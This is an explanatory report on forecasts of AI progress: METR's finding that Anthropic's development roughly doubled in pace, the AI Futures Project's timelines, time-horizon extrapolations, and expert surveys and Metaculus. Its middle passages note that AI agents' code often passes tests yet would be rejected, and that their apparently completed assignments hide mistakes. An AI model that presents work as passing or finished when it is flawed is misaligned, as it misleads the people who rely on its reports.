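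The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that an earlier estimate of 1.7, published with the model Haiku 5.5, left out the newest internal models. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

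METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

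According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, staff told METR that AI mainly helped people do their work rather than doing it for them, and that it had not yet contributed autonomously to the most crucial parts of training. METR did see signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

According to Anthropic's index, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The index doesn't measure the importance of the work Claude leads, so it is compatible with what the staff told METR.

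The Indian Express reported that, in informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

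### Other explanations for the acceleration

Ord reads the AECI scores differently because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, reports AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the evidence Anthropic hadn't redacted. That is a fair account of METR's reasoning, but outsiders can't judge whether Ord's objection holds against the redacted evidence.

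Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies. Its acceleration looks smaller when measured against their models than against its own earlier ones, and METR accepts that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding when he tested it on public data, but the results convinced him.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer another explanation. According to Naam's summary, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and it is unclear how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But Rodriguez reports that METR thinks a hiring spree or a lot of new data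 could have started the acceleration but not sustained it for so long.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. The redacted evidence included estimates of how much faster training had become, a breakdown of progress by computing power, data and algorithms, and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

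Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

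Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, it publicly reported that the speedup from AI was below that threshold, but METR later concluded that the report had understated the speedup. In November, Anthropic stated in documents for its planned stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expected of its next models.

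Even if correct, the finding covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, a caveat AP also reports. OpenAI's record suggests that an index of test scores can rise twice as fast while agents' success at everyday work improves at a different rate.

### More code, few extra releases

Outside the AI companies, Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan published in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so users may have gained even less.

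*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that had not. It reports a large increase in the amount of code added, which faded after about two months. Code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic quality checks also rose, and both stayed high. The analysis suggests that this later slowed the projects down. Projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

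Both results make sense if writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the effort behind a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and changes nothing else, each release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the old effort. The team can then release about 30% more. Even if coding took no effort, the team could release only 56% more.

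The same arithmetic can explain how Anthropic's staff reported 12-fold productivity while the company moved twice as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. Staff may also have overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's study did.

Review is a likely limit because more code means more to check, and AI-written code can look finished when it isn't. In August 2025, METR found agent-written code unacceptable even though it often passed every test. That code came from tasks in the developer trial, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research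 tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers have the same problem with newer models, whose apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct.

Suppose a senior developer has four hours a day to review changes and needs 30 minutes for each. She can review eight a day, whether colleagues or agents wrote them. If agents raise the number of changes to 20 a day, she can let 12 wait, spend 12 minutes on each, or find another way to check them. None of the output studies shows that review alone holds back releases, since teams also have to decide what is worth building. But an employer who replaces the people writing the code still needs someone who understands it well enough to reject it. The Bun port relied on existing tests for much of this checking.

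## Forecasts that extend measured trends

Workplace records cover only the past. To estimate when AI will do months of work alone, many forecasters take a measured trend and assume it will continue. With the time horizon, this takes one line of arithmetic. If H₀ is the current horizon, H a longer one and D the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂(H / H₀)

The extrapolation starts from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month of 167 hours is about ten times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7 doublings away.

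The model's 80% horizon was much shorter, at three to four hours. From three hours, it would take 5.8 doublings to reach a working month and 9.4 to reach a working year.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon of a month | 50% horizon of a year | 80% horizon of a month | 80% horizon of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | August 2028 | March 2028 | May 2029 |
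| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 | August 2029 | September 2031 |

The date for a working year therefore ranges from May 2028 to September 2031, depending on the doubling time and the required success rate. The starting value matters less, since starting the 80% columns at four hours would make their dates six weeks earlier at the fastest pace and three months earlier at the slowest. Starting from September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra could do about a working week, also gives April 2027 for a working month at the fastest pace.

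Forecasters who used the slower trend of 2025 got later dates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days, and put 80% success on month-long tasks four years away, or about 2029. The table gives March 2028 for the same milestone, assuming a doubling time of four months.

All these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains why many people expect it to shrink. Once AI has the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks, it should also be able to do tasks of several months, so later doublings should be easier. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the 50% horizon would reach a working year after 21 months instead of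 28. It would become infinite after 40 months, so a small assumption about the shape of the curve can affect the forecast more than the measurements do.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a reason the horizon might lose its meaning at this length. Few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a bug is an hour-long task, because people can break most large projects into pieces of a few weeks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the others, and together they might complete projects of any size. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a big project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing six months of work into pieces that can be done without that understanding could itself take two months.

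### The AI Futures Model

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025, it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research within about two years. The group now uses a mathematical model to estimate when AI will reach several milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

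The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in software. If a new method gives the same ability for half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The forecasters have three ways to decide how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

The original method was to choose the time horizon an automated coder would need and estimate when AI would reach it, but nobody knows what that horizon is. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation with his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that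 possibly no finite horizon would be enough.

By August, the group preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

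The result depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift, and estimates vary widely. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's second developer trial, as roughly a lower bound. With that starting value and the same doubling time, the automated coder would arrive around spring 2030. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. The doubling time is also partly based on that survey and an earlier one, between which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues think the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but point out that a constant bias would still leave the growth rate about right. However, the earlier survey covered only the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, so the two surveys sampled different groups.

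The third way uses revenue. According to the AI Futures Project, the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn, then calculate when its models would reach the corresponding score. Revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability because it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

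Kokotajlo's estimates for the three methods gave very similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is only a weak reason for confidence, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs but may still have been biased towards its existing views.

The full model, unlike a plain extrapolation, includes feedback. As AI takes over more coding, and later more research, software improves faster. Better software raises effective compute, which allows AI to take over more of the work. The model also includes factors that slow progress, such as slower growth in computing power and staff. Since August, it has included the time needed to train a new model before an improvement can have any effect.

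After the automated coder, the pace of progress depends mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable answers. On the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, however, choosing a direction was an earlier Opus model's weakest skill.

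### From 2032 to 2027 in ten months

The group's forecasts changed repeatedly in 2026. The table shows each forecaster's median, the date by which they thought the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving. For November, it shows the year in which they all consider the milestone likely.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
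| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The August medians had very wide ranges. Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

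The condition matters because some people in the industry want a slowdown. KSL reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September. If companies do slow down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will be hard to judge.

METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and that without AI it would have been only 1.2 times the old pace. By those estimates, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

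They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI does keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Each extra index point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
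| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. Such futures were very unlikely under the model, so the result depends on a small and unusual set of simulations. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. They considered several explanations for the model's error but could not settle on one. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

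### How much depends on evidence nobody outside can check

METR estimates that the acceleration was between 1.3-fold and 3-fold and that AI caused 80% of it, which would put the speedup due to AI between 1.2 and 2.1. If the acceleration was twofold but AI caused only half of it, the speedup would be 1.3. That is close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to thezvi. Whether the result was expected or moves forecasts by years therefore depends on METR's judgement of how much AI contributed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that judgement.

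The forecasts also depend on the acceleration continuing. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted that analysis.

Two of the methods in the table don't need METR's estimate of the cause. They use Anthropic's staff surveys and its ratings of how much work AI does, and they give dates in late 2027 and mid-2028. Leaving out METR's estimate would therefore make the forecast date later, but still not distant. However, both methods rely on Anthropic's figures about itself, and METR had criticised the company's use of an earlier survey. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar index.

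Other forecasters also became more alarmed in November. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who was speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Cotra said that some of the evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year, but she called for far more and better evidence. Mother Jones describes such near-term fears as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover. These forecasters belong to a small circle and were responding largely to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately.

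Zvi Mowshowitz, the author of thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He changed his view only slightly, because AI companies had already said publicly that their research was speeding up. He thinks people who changed their views a lot should have done so months earlier.

Karthik Tadepalli, the economist whose own test had supported METR's finding of an acceleration, did not move his forecast for superintelligence to 2027. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that computing power for experiments probably drove part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If some of Anthropic's acceleration came from running more experiments, AI contributed less to its own progress, and there is less feedback to extrapolate.

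### Whether the curve will flatten

Exponential growth in the horizon has to end somewhere, but it is hard to tell from the data how soon. Ge and colleagues reported in February 2026 that a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, fits the same data. In its simplest form, a logistic curve with ceiling L grows at the rate

r × (1 − H/L)

When the horizon H is far below the ceiling, the growth rate is almost constant at r, as in an exponential. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, growth would have slowed by less than 2% by the time the horizon reached 16 hours, which is far too little to notice in METR's data. A ceiling of 100 hours would be easier to detect, because growth would have slowed by 16% at 16 hours and by 40% at a 40-hour working week. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days it calculated in January,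 but the tasks are different, so the comparison can't show whether growth is slowing.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the earlier part of the data, used it to predict results up to six months later, and repeated the test with progressively more of the data. On three of the measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, a single straight line did worse than curves with faster recent growth. Two separate straight lines fitted best overall, one for models that answer directly and another, two to three times as steep, for the reasoning models that appeared from 2024 onwards.

 

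This is evidence that progress had not begun to slow by spring 2026. It doesn't rule out a later plateau, because none of the eight curves includes one. Epoch AI also found that several of the faster curves predicted about equally well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate from the data.

The link to reasoning models fits Ord's argument that much of the recent progress came from using more computing power, which developers can't keep increasing so quickly. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, and the one after that makes it more than five times as large. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that, it would reach a working year in October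 2029 instead of August 2028.

The AI Futures Model already allows for slower growth in computing power, and it projects that AI's own contribution to research will outweigh the slowdown. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the size of that contribution, and the main evidence on it is METR's partly redacted report.

Progress may also fail to carry over to tasks that are hard to check. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the data included only about a year of models from before the change, so Epoch AI could have missed a modest acceleration.

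Even within software, the horizon depends heavily on how easy the result is to verify. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on easy-to-verify software engineering (SWE) tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. A factor of 20 equals 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at a doubling time of four months. Naam found that the horizon is much shorter on everyday research work than on METR's tasks. Forecasters who extend the horizon trend therefore have to say which kind of work their date applies to.

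### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, could grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August their group gave a range of 70–90%. At 75%, an event that the scenario placed 18 months after publication would happen after 24 months.

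The average includes some predictions that were too high and others that were too low. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The speedup of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the initial estimate was too high. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory intended for publication, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one on the published graph, which contained an error.

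The scenario was also faster than the team behind it expected. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication and that other team members had later dates. It suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed. Still, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, so the slower pace counts against his forecast as well as the scenario.

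The group then overcorrected. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, partly because the group expected a smaller speedup from AI before that point. Eleven months later, the group thought it had underestimated that speedup.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours. By 5 March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours and had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. No model had yet passed 24 hours, but Cotra already considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year.

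Forecasters have made errors in both directions in the same exercise. In a survey about 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, participants expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected AI companies to earn only about half as much as the companies did. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is still open, though Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged it unlikely to come true.

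Trend forecasts have therefore been most useful for measurable quantities over a few months. They have been much less stable for milestones several years away, where they depend on guesses about what the milestone requires and how much AI will speed up its own development. Lifland's forecast dates moved by years during 2026, although the measurements behind them changed far less.

### From AI research to other work

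The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are both milestones for work within AI companies, so reaching them would not by itself show that AI could do the work of a lawyer or a sales manager. In 2025, Second Thoughts made a similar point about METR's original study, which many people took to mean that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years.

In the AI Futures Model, a superhuman AI researcher keeps improving its successors until AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli points out that people with later forecasts usually dispute this step. They expect a shortage of data from other fields to delay it, because a researcher inside an AI company can run thousands of programming experiments overnight but can't as easily find out whether a negotiation strategy works. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so it can't settle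 that dispute.

A superhuman AI researcher could perhaps design better robots for physical work, but someone would still have to build them, test them and sell them at a price employers would pay. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production, so Lifland adjusts its dates by judgement to allow for it.

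## What surveys and forecasting platforms predict

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 come from a few people who study AI progress full time. Surveys reach far more researchers, whose typical forecast is much later. The longest-running survey is by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace.

For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below for that round come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

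AI Impacts asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined answers and assuming that nothing disrupts scientific progress.

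| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

### Why every occupation comes decades after every task

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents in 2023 put it 69 years later, and respondents in 2024 put it 56 years later. The gap is smaller for the dates given a 10% chance, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports as 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

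One possible explanation is that respondents were thinking of adoption. AI Impacts' definition of FAOL requires only that the machines could be built, and the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, but some may have overlooked this. Even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi suggests that respondents may have expected people to bar AI from at least one job. Such a ban would delay FAOL indefinitely if respondents counted it.

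Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but that it looks like a framing effect if the two terms refer to the same event. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. Respondents may think of translating a text or fixing a bug when they read "task", and of a surgeon or a nanny when they read "occupation".

The forecast dates also depend on how they were calculated. Some respondents estimated the chance of a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others named the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. In the 2023 survey, the 50-year period ended in 2073. Someone who gave FAOL a 5% chance within 20 years and 20% within 50 had not said when it would reach 50%, so that date came from the shape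 of the fitted curve.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and found that the median expert gave only a 20% chance of full automation by 2048. The average forecast from the HLMI answers alone had been 50% by 2047. Part of the difference comes from including FAOL, and part from using the median expert instead of an average. If five people put the chance at 5%, 10%, 20%, 75% and 90%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%.

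Many answers may have been rough guesses. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers for full automation of labor (FAOL) were all round numbers: 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

The 2023 survey also covered single tasks, some of them long. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website by 2028. According to VentureBeat, they expected that AI could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 22 years, and solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. The second estimate falls in 2050, three years after the date for HLMI, although a machine that did every task better than people would presumably do this one better too. Respondents seem to give later dates when they have a specific, difficult example in mind,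 which may also help explain the dates for FAOL.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

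The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that outperformed 90% of lawyers and accountants but only half of conference organisers would not qualify.

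The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, but expected it by 2047 if it happened.

People who quote 2050 often omit that the date assumes the AI will arrive at some point. With an 80% chance that it ever arrives, and half of that chance falling by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. It would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians.

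The panel's own later opinion determines whether the forecast is counted as correct, so forecasters have to predict other people's judgement as well as the technology. Such questions are easy to misreport. For example, expecting 30% of a panel to choose a scenario is different from giving that scenario a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of an earlier question of this kind after readers of the Effective Altruism Forum found an error.

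When the same survey opened, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already above the public's forecast and 0.3 hours below the experts'.

The experts also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, or 1.2 doublings, within about eight months, but allowed at least three years for the next 1.2 doublings, from 3.4 to eight hours. They seem either to have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or not to have compared their two answers. If horizons doubled every seven months, they would grow from Claude Mythos Preview's 3 hours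 6 minutes to eight hours by early 2027.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a community prediction. Two of its questions concern general AI, and each requires a single system to pass several tests.

The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has the easier criteria. The system must pass for a person in a text conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

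Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires the system to pass a two-hour conversation test, with images and audio, against judges trying to expose it as a machine. The system must also assemble a complex model car from instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems.

| Date of the community prediction | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
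|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Between February and October 2025, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved more than three years later, although METR's time horizons grew rapidly that year. The two trends don't necessarily conflict, because being able to complete longer programming tasks helps little with some of Metaculus's criteria, such as building a model car. In October, the Metaculus forecast ranged from October 2028 to June 2045. Longterm Wiki summarises a warning that a system could pass every test and still not act independently enough to replace a worker.

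The July medians predate METR's November report on Anthropic, so they can't show whether Metaculus forecasters found that evidence as persuasive as the AI Futures Project did.

### How much depends on the definition

Forecasts are earlier under other definitions of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers that October. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five years, which puts the median between 2029 and 2031. The sample is too small to represent the field.

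In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Forecast | What AI must do | Physical work included? | Feasible or in use? | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests | No | Publicly demonstrated | August 2028 |
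| Cybernews poll | A wide range of intellectual tasks | No | Must exist | 2029–2031 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass a harder set of tests | One assembly task | Publicly demonstrated | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | Feasible | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task, more cheaply than people | Yes | Feasible | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | On sale, at up to five times the cost of people | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
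| AI Impacts, FAOL | Every occupation, more cheaply than people | Yes | Feasible | 2098 |

Much of the spread among the earlier forecasts comes from differing definitions. Passing four tests, or doing a wide range of tasks, requires far less than outperforming experts in every office occupation. On Metaculus, the forecast date for the harder set of tests is about four years later than for the easier set.

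The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI is harder to attribute to definitions. HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, whereas the institute's AGI excludes physical work and can cost up to five times as much as people. The institute also surveyed its panel 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress. Its forecast should therefore be earlier, but its experts' median is eight years later, even before adjusting for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Its requirement that AI beat a professional at the 90th percentile may account for some of this. The rest probably comes from who answered and how the two organisations asked.

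Forecasts also differ when the criteria are the same. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria, gives an expected date of 2036. That date is an average, and a few very late dates can push an average well beyond the median.

None of these medians is a forecast of when AI will do most paid work. Alexander considers that separately, giving a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. Portfolio reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, which is far from replacing the people who work those hours.

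### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Expertise in training AI models doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting when AI will replace accountants. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace advises readers to treat the survey's forecasts as rough estimates. In 2023, only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Superforecasters have been accurate in the past, but nobody has a long record of forecasting 25 years ahead.

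People who don't reply can also bias a survey. AI Impacts pays respondents and keeps its invitations vague to limit this. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier. A more representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less than they used to. These researchers know more about unreleased models but have a financial interest in the technology's success.

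Survey answers become outdated quickly. Between the latest AI Impacts survey and its publication, the length of tasks AI could complete grew from under an hour to about a working week. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

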